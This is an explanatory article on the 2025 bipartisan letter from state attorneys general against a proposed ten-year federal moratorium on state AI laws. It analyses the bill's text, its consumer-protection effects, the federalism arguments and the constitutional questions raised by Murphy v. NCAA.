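# The state attorneys general's 2025 letter against a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws

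## The letter of 16 May 2025 and who signed it

On 16 May 2025, forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to the leaders of Congress and asked them to reject a ban on state regulation of artificial intelligence. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee had put the ban into that year's budget bill. The ban would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing most laws aimed at AI for ten years. The House passed the bill with the ban included the following week. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

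### Background

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, who advises state agencies and represents the state in court. The most relevant part of the job here is consumer protection. Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and the attorney general enforces it by investigating companies, suing them on the public's behalf and seeking penalties. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. In the others, the governor or the legislature chooses, except in Tennessee, where the state supreme court does.

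StateScoop noted in *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject ‘irresponsible’ state AI law moratorium* that state legislatures have mostly given attorneys general the job of enforcing their AI laws. The signers were therefore defending their own powers as well as their residents, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also displace all state law on a subject. Congress usually replaces the state laws it preempts with federal rules. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites two recent privacy bills as models, the American Data Privacy Protection Act and the American Privacy Rights Act. Each would have set national privacy standards, overriding some state privacy laws and leaving others in place.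 The think tank also cites the Clean Air Act, which sets minimum federal standards and lets states adopt stricter ones.

The AI provision contained no such standards. It was a temporary bar on enforcing state law, and Congress had no general AI statute to fill the gap. Its supporters had a precedent in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which took away states' power to tax internet access without creating a federal equivalent. The Center for American Progress answers that the tax law dealt with one narrow, well-defined activity. That seems right as far as it goes, since the tax law only cost states some revenue, while a bar on enforcing AI laws would remove their say over a technology used in hiring, medicine, elections and much else.

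The moratorium was part of a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate by simple majority if its provisions concern federal spending or revenue. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025, so they could pass the moratorium in the reconciliation bill without Democratic votes but would have needed at least seven to pass it separately. House Republicans linked the moratorium to the budget by telling a hearing that the federal government needed it to implement AI in its own work, according to KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*.

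### What the attorneys general wrote

The signatories addressed the letter to House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader John Thune, both Republicans, and to House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries and Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, both Democrats. They sent it on a Friday. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the House Budget Committee was preparing to take up the bill that Sunday night. The signatories wrote through the National Association of Attorneys General, their professional body. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI* describes the letter as an official policy letter of the association.

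The attorneys general asked only that Congress reject the moratorium. They did not ask for changes to its wording or a shorter term, and they took no position on the rest of the budget bill.

The attorneys general first objected to the ban's reach, calling it "sweeping and wholly destructive" of reasonable state efforts against known harms. They wrote that it would disrupt hundreds of enacted and pending measures in states run by either party. According to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by StateScoop, 48 states and Puerto Rico had introduced AI bills in the 2025 sessions, and 26 states had adopted at least 75 new measures.

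The attorneys general wrote that states had stepped in on data privacy and the harms of social media because Congress had passed no general law on either, and they expected AI to go the same way. State AI laws, they added, had taken years of work with consumers, industry and advocates, and a ten-year ban would also block state laws on problems that nobody could yet foresee. Their main objection was that the bill proposed no federal scheme to replace the state laws, so Americans would lose the protections they had and get nothing in return. To impose such a ban "while Congress fails to act in this area is irresponsible", they wrote.

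The signatories conceded that AI holds real promise, that its national security side belongs to the federal government, and that the United States should aim to lead the world in the technology. They also offered to work with Congress on federal rules. They objected to removing state law before a federal law was in place, but did not claim that AI is too dangerous to develop or that states should have the last word on it.

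The press releases issued with the letter were blunter. Several offices used shared text warning that any effort to stop state AI laws would leave AI "entirely unregulated at any level". That overstates the case, because federal law would still have applied, as would some state laws that treat AI the same as anything else.

### The four lead signatories

Democrats Phil Weiser of Colorado and Charity Clark of Vermont led the letter with Republicans Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and John Formella of New Hampshire. Their offices issued mostly the same press release text, so the differences between the four appear mainly in their personal statements.

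Weiser, a Democrat, said in the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs urging Congress not to prohibit* (2025) that Congress would ideally be leading on AI, and that its failure to do so "is forcing states to act". He said a ten-year ban on state AI laws would be a huge mistake when people were only beginning to understand what the technology could do.

Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser had the most complicated record of the four. In 2024 Colorado had passed one of the country's most ambitious AI laws, S.B. 24-205, which targets discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. Weiser's office was to enforce the law, but he had reservations about it. Eleven days before the letter, Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, told state senators that a bill to amend the law was "inadequate" to deal with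 its "unintended and problematic consequences". He recommended delaying the law if they could not fix the problems before the session ended.

Weiser returned to the point later in 2025, when Congress was again considering a moratorium. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he wrote that federal law should override state law in most areas of AI if the federal standards were robust and state attorneys general could enforce them. If a state passes a bad law, he argued, the remedy is to improve that law, not to block every state from legislating. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the Colorado law, and two weeks later the US Justice Department joined the case against the state. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, reports that Weiser's office agreed that same day to pause enforcement, and that Colorado lawmakers then advanced a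 narrower replacement. Weiser's signature on the May letter is best read as a defense of states' power to make such laws, including the power to pass bad ones and then correct them.

Skrmetti, a Republican appointed by the Tennessee Supreme Court, spoke more about the technology industry than about Congress. In the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025), he said that state and federal efforts together had been "at best, barely enough to protect consumers from Big Tech", and that AI would amplify all the existing risks and add new ones. He predicted that without state oversight Americans would suffer repeated violations of privacy, consumer protection and antitrust law. He kept campaigning while the bill was in the Senate. The Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress* records his joint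 press conference with Nick Brown, the Democratic attorney general of Washington State, and one senator from each party.

Formella, also a Republican and an appointee of New Hampshire's governor, had dealt with one of the best-known early cases of AI deception. Before the state's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received automated calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Formella's office brought criminal charges against the political consultant behind the calls. His statement on the letter was the mildest of the four. According to InDepthNH's *Formella Joins Effort Opposing Prohibiting States from Enforcing Artificial Intelligence Regulations*, he said that AI's risks "must be addressed responsibly" and that the amendment would strip away protections "without offering any solution to fill the void". His version of the shared text also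 omits a phrase about "the absence of federal leadership" that appears in the Colorado and Tennessee releases. He may have preferred not to criticize a Congress run by his own party.

Clark, a Democrat, had sued Meta in 2023 and TikTok in 2024 over harm to young users. She called AI "a new frontier for consumer protection" and said she wanted to protect elections, consumers at risk from scams, and the privacy of personal data. Vermont Business Magazine published her statement in *AG Clark leads bipartisan letter to Congress opposing amendment*.

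All four spoke as consumer protection officials. The harms they listed in their releases were explicit material, election interference, deception, exploitation and harassment. State prosecutors and consumer lawyers already handle most of these in other forms. None mentioned the larger dangers that some researchers see in advanced AI, such as a loss of human control, and none based their case on states' rights as a principle.

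### Forty signatures, thirty-seven states

The attorneys general of 37 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands signed the letter. Most accounts count all 40, while State AG Report's *Bipartisan AGs* gives 37, the number of states. Some releases, such as the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition Urging Congress to Oppose Efforts Prohibiting* (2025), give 39 because they count only the colleagues their own attorney general joined.

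Sorting the signatories by the party of each officeholder in May 2025 gives this result:

| Group | Number | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who signed | 23 | Arizona, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, District of Columbia, Hawaii, Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, New Jersey, New Mexico, New York, North Carolina, Oregon, Rhode Island, Vermont, Washington, Wisconsin |
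| Republicans who signed | 15 | Arkansas, Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Hampshire, North Dakota, Ohio, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, South Dakota, Tennessee, Utah, Virginia |
| Territories that signed | 2 | American Samoa, US Virgin Islands |
| Republicans who did not sign | 13 | Alabama, Alaska, Florida, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Kentucky, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, Texas, West Virginia, Wyoming |

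Every Democratic state attorney general signed the letter, while 15 Republicans signed and 13 did not. "Bipartisan" is therefore a fair description. The Republican signatures are more informative than the Democratic ones because those 15 were opposing part of their own party's main bill of the year. But nobody could have predicted a near-unanimous Senate vote from that split.

The thirteen attorneys general who did not sign the letter did not necessarily support the moratorium. None of them appears to have given a public reason for not signing, and an attorney general may stay off a joint letter for reasons that have little to do with its subject. The clearest case is Raúl Labrador of Idaho, who did not sign the May letter but signed a second one in November 2025, when a similar ban was under discussion. His office lists him among the officials who had "successfully opposed" the ban that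 summer. He also relied more on constitutional grounds than the four leaders did, saying he would never support the federal government telling a state how it may protect its citizens "within the framework of the Constitution".

Other officials in the same states also objected. In a June 2025 letter, a group of Republican governors including Ivey and Dunleavy supported the budget bill as a whole but refused to back a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". The governors of Alabama, Alaska, Georgia, Idaho and Iowa signed it, as did Jim Pillen of Nebraska. News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska’s Pillen among 17 Republican governors to oppose congressional AI moratorium* gives the total number of Republican governors against the measure as 17. A governor does not speak for an attorney general, so this is only indirect evidence about the thirteen offices. The evidence from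 Florida is more direct but much later. The Florida Channel's *9/8/26 Capitol Update Extended* (2026) recorded Attorney General James Uthmeier's announcement in September 2026 that his office would help draft a state law regulating AI.

### The 2023 comment

The letter quotes a 2023 document in which attorneys general had set out what they wanted from the federal government. That year the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy, asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable. Twenty-three attorneys general replied jointly in June. Weiser and Skrmetti led the reply with William Tong of Connecticut, a Democrat, and Jason Miyares of Virginia, a Republican.

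The attorneys general recommended rules that vary with the risk, with more oversight for some uses of AI, especially those in which AI makes or informs decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser urges federal agency to prioritize transparent, risk-based approach* (2023) summarizes the requests: transparency, reliable testing and assessment, and government oversight and enforcement for high-risk uses. The attorneys general also wanted states to be able to enforce the federal rules alongside federal agencies.

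The 2023 comment called for federal standards when no moratorium was in prospect. This suggests that the 2025 letter's offer to work with Congress was more than a courtesy from officials who would resist any federal law that limited their authority. The evidence is not conclusive, because asking for federal rules is different from agreeing that those rules should replace state ones. Weiser later went further on that question than the joint letter did.

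All 23 offices that signed the 2023 comment also signed the 2025 letter. The 17 new signatories included seven offices with Republican attorneys general: Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Hampshire, North Dakota and Utah.

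## What the moratorium would have done to consumer protection

The *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, as the U.S. House of Representatives passed it on 22 May 2025, would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any of their own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The moratorium was subsection (c) of Section 43201, which would also have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI.

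The moratorium would have barred states only from enforcing their AI laws. Existing laws would not have been repealed, legislatures could have passed new ones, and states could have enforced them all once the ten years ended. It was unclear whether a private person could have sued under such a law during the moratorium. A private plaintiff is not a state, but a state court that orders a company to pay is arguably enforcing state law.

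The moratorium's definitions covered much more than chatbots. An AI system was any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that runs even partly on AI, which would include a car or a hospital scheduling program with a single AI component. An automated decision system was any computational process that is derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI and issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making". This definition includes credit scores and insurers' risk ratings because it covers statistical modeling, which is much older than modern AI.

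### The exceptions

States could still have enforced:

- laws whose main purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI or make it easier to adopt, for instance by speeding up permits;
- laws that put no substantive requirement on AI, unless federal law imposes the requirement or a generally applicable law imposes it "in the same manner" on other systems with "comparable functions" (any fee also had to be reasonable and equal);
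- any provision "to the extent that" violating it carries a criminal penalty.

The House text was poorly drafted in a way that mattered for consumer law. It joined the clauses on pro-AI laws, substantive requirements and fees with the word "and". On a strict reading, a state law had to satisfy all of them to be exempt, and an ordinary fraud statute would fail because its main purpose is not to help AI. If each clause works alone, the ban would cover almost nothing, because any law that charges no fee is exempt, including Colorado's AI Act. IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, lists laws without a fee or bond as exempt. The drafters presumably meant something in between, exempting a law if it helps AI, or if it treats AI like comparable technology and charges no special fee. A court would probably have reached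 that result, but only by correcting the text.

### When the criminal exception entered

The attorneys general were responding to an earlier version of the moratorium. Neither the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), dated 11 May, nor the U.S. House of Representatives' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), as the Budget Committee reported it on 20 May, had an exception for criminal penalties. The exception first appears in the text the House passed two days later, so it was added after the letter. Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* reports that the House Rules Committee added it.

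An Energy and Commerce spokesperson said in IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* that the committee made the change after consulting consumer protection groups. It wanted to protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material and keep criminal penalties for abuses of AI, the spokesperson said. The letter may have helped, but the spokesperson didn't credit it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, pointed out that the first Senate draft dropped the exception again.

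The exception for laws with criminal penalties would have been of limited use to attorneys general, because most of their consumer protection work is civil. It would also have given legislatures an odd incentive to make violations of AI rules a crime to try to keep those rules in force.

The committee text had barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation" regulating AI, and the House also narrowed this to a state's own laws. That change clearly left out of the ban the federal statutes that state attorneys general enforce, including the robocall and children's privacy laws. But the House also replaced "regulating" with "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating," which is arguably broader. It dropped "software" and "application" from the definition of an AI system, which probably changed little because "tool" and "utility" cover most programs.

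### The harms and the state laws

The letter's consumer protection argument has four premises: AI already harms consumers, state laws address those harms, the moratorium would stop states from enforcing those laws, and no federal law would replace them.

The evidence of harm in mid-2025 consisted mostly of individual cases. IAPP reported that speakers at a House hearing the day before the floor vote raised the suicide of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot. A court had already allowed a lawsuit against the company over his death to proceed. *A 10-Year AI Moratorium Will Leave Americans ‘Manipulated’* (2025), published in The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian group's news outlet, described a 16-year-old in Kentucky who took his own life after a blackmailer used software to turn his photos into fake nudes.

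Stronger evidence came later, in August 2025, when Skrmetti led 44 attorneys general in a warning to AI companies. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) cites internal documents in which Meta approved sexualized roleplay between its chatbots and children as young as eight. In December, attorneys general from more than 40 states and territories wrote to AI companies again, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

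These cases do not show how common the harm is, and the letter does not measure how much AI adds to blackmail and fraud, which existed long before it. But attorneys general don't usually wait for national statistics before acting on a deceptive or dangerous product, and the Meta documents concern company policy rather than a single disputed death.

The case that state laws address these harms is more mixed. The letter lists laws on AI-made explicit images, deceptive deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and spam calls, as well as laws requiring chatbots to identify themselves. Its footnotes cite pending bills as well as enacted laws, so the list overstates the protections consumers already had. The Washington Stand wrote that the moratorium would block an estimated 75 laws in 26 states, but that figure matches the number of measures states had adopted in 2025, and the moratorium's exceptions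 might have spared some of them.

There was also little evidence that the laws worked, since most were too new. Colorado's AI Act had not yet taken effect, and Weiser had just asked legislators to delay it. Some rules would do little against the worst cases. For example, telling users that they are talking to a machine does not help a teenager who already knows it.

The letter's warning about problems nobody could yet foresee has held up better. In May 2025 states had barely begun to regulate companion chatbots, which act as a user's friend or partner. California's law on them took effect in January 2026, and the law firm Jones Walker reports dozens of similar bills, some already enacted. Another firm, Alston & Bird (2026), lists companion chatbots among the six main areas of state AI regulation, along with surveillance pricing and frontier models (the most capable AI systems). The moratorium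 would have stopped states from enforcing most of these newer laws until 2035.

### Seven hard cases

Some opponents described the ban as total. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) said that states could not enforce "any AI-related laws", though the same page reprints the exceptions. The effects described below assume the reading the drafters probably intended.

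| State law | Committee text, 11 May | House text, 22 May |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act | Blocked | Blocked |
| Utah's chatbot disclosure rule | Blocked | Blocked |
| Civil remedies for election deepfakes | Blocked | Blocked |
| Tennessee's criminal law on AI-made child abuse images | Disputed | Spared |
| Right to opt out of profiling | Disputed | Disputed |
| Older robocall laws | Spared | Spared |
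| State price-fixing suit against RealPage | Disputed | Disputed |

Colorado's AI Act is the clearest example of a law the moratorium would have covered. It requires companies that build or use high-risk AI systems to guard against discrimination, assess risks and keep records. These requirements apply specifically to automated decision systems, and the penalties are civil. In its analysis of the committee text, IAPP names the act as an apparent target.

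Utah requires businesses that use generative AI with consumers to disclose it when asked, and some licensed professionals must disclose it without being asked. The state does not require similar disclosure for recorded phone menus. Violations carry civil penalties.

Many states let candidates sue over deceptive AI-made videos of themselves. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*, from a firm that tracks state legislation, lists disclaimer rules for political deepfakes among the laws likely to be blocked. Civil remedies that apply only to AI would also have been vulnerable, though a state could have defended a law that covered all doctored videos. Some statutes would have survived only in part. Minnesota makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes before an election and lets courts issue injunctions against them. The House text protected the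 criminal penalty, but a defendant could have challenged the injunctions.

In 2024 Tennessee extended its child sexual exploitation crimes to AI-made images. Under the committee text, the state would have had to argue that it was treating those images exactly like photographs. The outcome was uncertain. MultiState lists general laws on child sexual abuse images as likely to survive, but criminal provisions specific to AI fraud as likely to be blocked. The House text would have spared Tennessee's law because it exempted laws that carry criminal penalties.

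The right to opt out of profiling is harder to classify. Many state privacy laws let people refuse automated profiling used in important decisions about them, such as loans or jobs. Frazier and Thierer (2025) defend the moratorium in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a paper on the website of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They argue that general privacy laws would survive but that provisions burdening only AI might not. The opt-out right is part of a general law, yet it applies to the kind of scoring that the bill calls an automated decision system. California's privacy regulator would have faced the same difficulty with its October 2025 rules on automated decisions.

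State robocall laws, some of them decades old, restrict automatic dialers and artificial or prerecorded voices. Because they can apply to AI voices and tape recordings alike, they fit the moratorium's exception for generally applicable laws, while a new law aimed only at AI voices would not.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Arizona and the District of Columbia sued the company under their own antitrust laws, claiming that the software helps competing landlords coordinate prices. The same laws apply to landlords who fix rents without software, which suggests that the suits would have survived the moratorium. But an order against RealPage would probably limit the data its software may use, and the company could have called that a data-handling requirement on an automated decision system. The House text would still have let states sue under federal antitrust law.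 Cities that had banned rent-setting software, such as San Francisco, would have had a much weaker case for keeping their bans.

### Whether ordinary consumer law would have survived

The moratorium's defenders said states would keep their main tools. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the House's bipartisan AI task force, told the May hearing that states could still use fraud and deception laws that do not target AI specifically. Kelley Drye read the provision similarly. Frazier and Thierer add civil rights law, product defect law and common-law claims. They also quote a 2024 advisory by the Massachusetts attorney general, whose office signed the letter a year later, which said that existing state laws cover AI "just as they would in any other context".

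States have recently used general laws to bring cases against AI companies. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 on deceptive trade practice and safety grounds, according to Jones Walker. Pennsylvania has used professional licensing law to seek an order against Character.AI over chatbots presented as medical providers. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that regulators in nearly every state could do the same without an AI statute.

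But those states sued with no moratorium in force. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, opened Skrmetti and Brown's joint press conference in June 2025 by warning that Congress could stop reasonable theft and fraud laws, according to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025). Her warning was too strong if the moratorium would have worked as its drafters likely intended. The better argument for Skrmetti's side is that companies would have contested every case with an AI component, whatever the drafters intended.

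Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI shows how such a dispute might go. The exception for generally applicable laws compares AI with other "models and systems", but licensing law mostly governs people. Character.AI could have argued that a human doctor is not a comparable system, so the exception did not apply. The state might have won, but litigating the question could have added months or years to the case, and some attorneys general would have settled for less money or never sued.

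Frazier and Thierer accept that the phrase "comparable functions" could lead to litigation. They expect courts to lean toward the states, because judges often presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it clearly said so. They acknowledge a debate over whether that presumption applies when a statute expressly preempts state law, as the moratorium would have.

The moratorium covered automated decision systems by name, and its definition included ordinary statistical models. It could therefore have blocked a law that two of its careful defenders recommend to states. They suggest that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could strengthen its anti-discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems" instead of singling out AI. If they could miss this conflict, state legislators would have struggled to know which laws were safe.

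NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, has since read a similar exception narrowly. In 2026 it opposed a state chatbot bill, SB 2171, partly on the basis of White House recommendations that leave room for generally applicable child protection laws. It argued that this exception did not cover the bill's child safety rules. The bill applied specifically to chatbots, so the example doesn't show that companies would have fought every fraud case.

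Even if every general law had survived, consumers would have lost rules meant to prevent harm. Many AI laws require testing, disclosure or record-keeping in advance, while fraud and product liability suits usually come after someone has been hurt. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued at the May hearing that "prevention is the cure" for many AI harms. Whether general law alone is enough depends on how well these advance requirements work, and in 2025 there was little evidence either way.

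### What federal law would have covered

The attorneys general were right that the bill put nothing in place of state law, but Frazier and Thierer point out that federal rules on discrimination, privacy and deceptive practices would still have applied, and that Congress could have passed new ones at any time. Congress did act on one of the harms that worried the attorneys general. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed three days after the letter, requires internet platforms to remove sexually explicit images shared without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones.

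That law does not cover hiring software, rent algorithms or election deepfakes. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive AI products, but it is one agency for the whole country, and states cannot enforce its main statute. Skrmetti doubted that Congress would fill the gaps. "Technology moves fast and Congress moves slow," he told an interviewer in June 2025. He also said he did not want lawsuits or legislation to cripple American AI companies.

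Frazier and Thierer reply that Congress has removed state rules before without writing full replacements. Besides the internet tax law, they cite the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which barred state rules that kept companies out of the telephone business. But the same section weakens the comparison, because it let states keep requirements necessary to "safeguard the rights of consumers", provided they did not favor one competitor over another. States could still write consumer rules specifically for telephone companies, while the moratorium would have stopped them from enforcing most such rules for AI.

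## The federalism argument and the case for one national rule

Opponents of the moratorium argued that Congress should not stop states from acting on AI while declining to act itself. They also argued that Congress might lack the constitutional power to impose such a ban. People often conflated this constitutional claim with the political one.

The forty attorneys general made only the political claim and did not call the moratorium unconstitutional in their letter. Nick Brown of Washington, who signed it, seemed to concede the constitutional point a month later. He said at a June 2025 press conference with Skrmetti that everyone recognized that the federal government could preempt state AI regulation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee transcript. He added that it "really shouldn't do that when there's no other protections at the federal level".

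### The case for leaving states free to act

States had moved faster than Congress. Senator Cantwell told the same press conference that 24 states had passed AI laws in 2024. In May, the Washington State Attorney General's Office quoted Brown as calling a ten-year limit dangerous "at the pace technology and AI moves". But Skrmetti said that abuses on social media "took a long time to be addressed by the governments", and that states were only now acting.

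Congress has been slow partly because of the dispute over state power itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls digital privacy the nearest precedent for the moratorium debate. Federal lawmakers called for preempting state privacy laws, and disagreement over preemption then blocked the recent federal bills. A ten-year moratorium could have made a federal AI law less likely, because companies that dislike varied state rules would have had much less reason to support a national standard.

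States can also test different rules. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) argues that this produces evidence about what works without committing the whole country to one of them. It cites SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, but the debate over it showed that large AI companies opposed binding rules on their models after telling Congress that they supported oversight.

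Frazier and Thierer reply that states could still have experimented with technology-neutral laws. But it is hard to see how a state could write a technology-neutral version of a rule requiring developers to test an AI model before releasing it.

The rest of the political claim is that state officials answer to the people their laws protect. This argument applies well to a Colorado law on Colorado employers, but less well to California's SB 1047. A developer is unlikely to build one model for California and another for Ohio, so the bill would in practice have shaped what people in Ohio could use, though they have no vote for California's legislature.

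### The case for one rule

Supporters of the moratorium objected to states setting their own AI rules. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, planned "a regulatory sandbox for AI" that would keep states from overregulating, according to Kiowa County Press's *US House Republicans aim to ban state-level AI laws for 10 years*. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out products under lighter rules. Reason Foundation's *Congress attempts to standardize AI rules, but legal challenges remain* (2025) quotes Frazier and Thierer's warning of a "growing patchwork of parochial regulatory policies".

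Frazier and Thierer list Representative Jay Obernolte and Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, among those who argued that uniform rules would make it cheaper to operate nationwide, especially for startups. Polis had himself signed Colorado's AI Act.

Supporters of the moratorium cited the number of AI bills more than any other figure. Frazier and Thierer count more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. The Spokesman-Review reports a similar total from the National Conference of State Legislatures. But companies only have to comply with bills that become law, and states adopted far fewer measures that year than they considered. The number of bills is therefore better evidence of where state policy might go than of the rules companies already had to follow.

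The evidence on compliance costs is thin. Frazier and Thierer point to bills in New York and Illinois that would each have required AI developers to file their own reports and undergo outside audits. "Such costs quickly add up", they write, especially for smaller labs and startups, but they give no figures. The New York bill is a poor example of a burden on small firms, since the version legislators passed in June 2025 applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training.

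Some of the better support for a single national rule comes from opponents of the moratorium. Weiser told Congress later in 2025 that state action risked creating a "patchwork quilt of obligations", and he said his own state's law put unnecessary costs on businesses using AI in hiring. Americans for Responsible Innovation also accepts that federal preemption would in principle spare startups and small firms high compliance costs. Neither Weiser nor the group estimates how much businesses would save.

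Six Democratic attorneys general called the worry overstated in a letter to Senate leaders on 23 June 2025. According to Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025), they argued that states regularly work together and build on each other's laws. A company can usually comply with differing state rules by following the strictest, at some cost, but it cannot comply with two rules that contradict each other. The Reason Foundation warned of an "impossible maze of contradictory requirements" but did not name two laws that conflict.

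Supporters also argued that AI is interstate commerce, so Congress should regulate it. The Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, bases its case for preemption partly on "the constitutional imperative of an integrated national market". Goodman (2025), in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, objects that much AI use is local. Her example is a Tennessee company that makes educational software for Tennessee schools.

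The federalism objection is probably weak legally, because the Supreme Court has long let Congress regulate local business that, added up across the country, affects interstate commerce. It is stronger on policy. One national rule makes most sense for the development of AI models, which companies build once and sell everywhere, and much less sense for how a landlord or a school uses them. Goodman notes that Thierer's earlier moratorium proposal mainly targeted new state agencies for general-purpose AI and left room for transparency rules. The White House's 2026 framework for AI legislation also gives states more latitude over the use of AI than over its development, according to *Constitutional Collision*, an analysis by the law firm MBHB. The House moratorium covered both use and development, so its supporters' best argument justified a considerably narrower ban than the one they proposed.

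Competition with China was the other main argument for the moratorium. The attorneys general shared its supporters' goal, and Skrmetti said he wanted America "to be AI dominant", but the two sides disagreed about whether state rules would slow American companies enough to matter. Goodman and Just Security both argue that regulation can speed adoption by building public trust, and Goodman cites cars and medicines as examples. That is plausible for some rules, but fifty sets of rules might not have the same effect.

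### What the Supreme Court decided in Murphy

The constitutional claim relies on the anticommandeering doctrine, the rule that Congress may regulate people and firms but may not order states to pass laws or forbid them to. The Supreme Court used it in 1992 to strike down a federal law that made states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress instructed or take ownership of it. In 1997 the Court rejected a federal requirement that local police run background checks on handgun buyers.

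The most important precedent for the moratorium is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murphy v. Nat'l Collegiate Athletic Ass'n* (2018), which concerned sports betting. A federal law barred most states from authorizing such betting but did not make the betting itself a federal crime. In 2014 New Jersey repealed part of its ban so that casinos and racetracks could take bets. The National Collegiate Athletic Association and several professional leagues sued, arguing that Congress commandeers a state only when it orders the state to do something, not when it forbids something. The Court called this distinction "empty". Seven of the nine justices joined that central holding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018).

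The leagues also argued that the betting law was ordinary preemption. The Court answered with a test in two parts:

- the provision must exercise a power that the Constitution gives to Congress;
- it must be best read as regulating private actors, not states.

The ban on state authorization failed the second part because it only limited what laws states could have. It gave nobody a federal right to run a betting business and placed no federal restriction on anyone who did.

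The Court then explained why other laws with similar wording are valid. Its example was the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, under which no state may "enact or enforce any law" relating to airlines' rates, routes or services. The Court held that this phrasing, which reads like an order to the states, does not decide whether the act is valid. In substance, the act gives airlines "a federal right to engage in certain conduct" subject only to federal limits, and a state law that interferes with that right is preempted in the ordinary way.

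### Which side the moratorium falls on

Like the airline law, the moratorium was worded as a ban on states enforcing certain laws. After *Murphy*, that wording alone would not have made it unconstitutional. It is harder to say whether the moratorium would have given AI companies a federal right when Congress had no AI rules of its own.

Just Security calls this "not a close case". The airline law worked within a comprehensive federal scheme for the industry, whereas the moratorium's text did not claim to regulate private conduct and no federal scheme for AI existed. Just Security argues that if Congress could create a right just by telling states to stop, any command to the states could pass as preemption. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, likewise argues that the provision strained the limits of preemption because it displaced state law whether or not that law conflicted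 with a federal one, but he overstates its reach by describing it as barring all state AI law.

*Moratoria After Murphy* gives the fullest reply. Its author, Riggs, a Yale law student who thinks the moratorium was a bad idea, argues that Congress can create a right not to be subject to state laws of a particular kind. He says the airline law is best understood this way too, because it does not free airlines to do whatever they like. They must still obey state laws against prostitution, for example, even though those laws limit the services they can offer.

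Riggs also argues that Congress can preempt state laws without a federal regulatory scheme. The Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption provision for lack of one. Suppose Congress sets labeling rules for drugs and bars states from adding their own. If Congress later repealed its rules but kept the bar, Riggs argues, the bar would not become a command to the states.

Riggs's argument seems more persuasive. Under his reading, the doctrine would still invalidate the betting law, which stopped states from lifting restrictions on private businesses. Nobody could describe that as a right those businesses held. The moratorium would have stopped states from imposing restrictions, which is much easier to describe as a right of the companies concerned. Riggs also discusses the difficulty that a ban on new laws alone would leave people in different states with different freedoms. The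 House text would have avoided this by barring enforcement of both existing and new laws.

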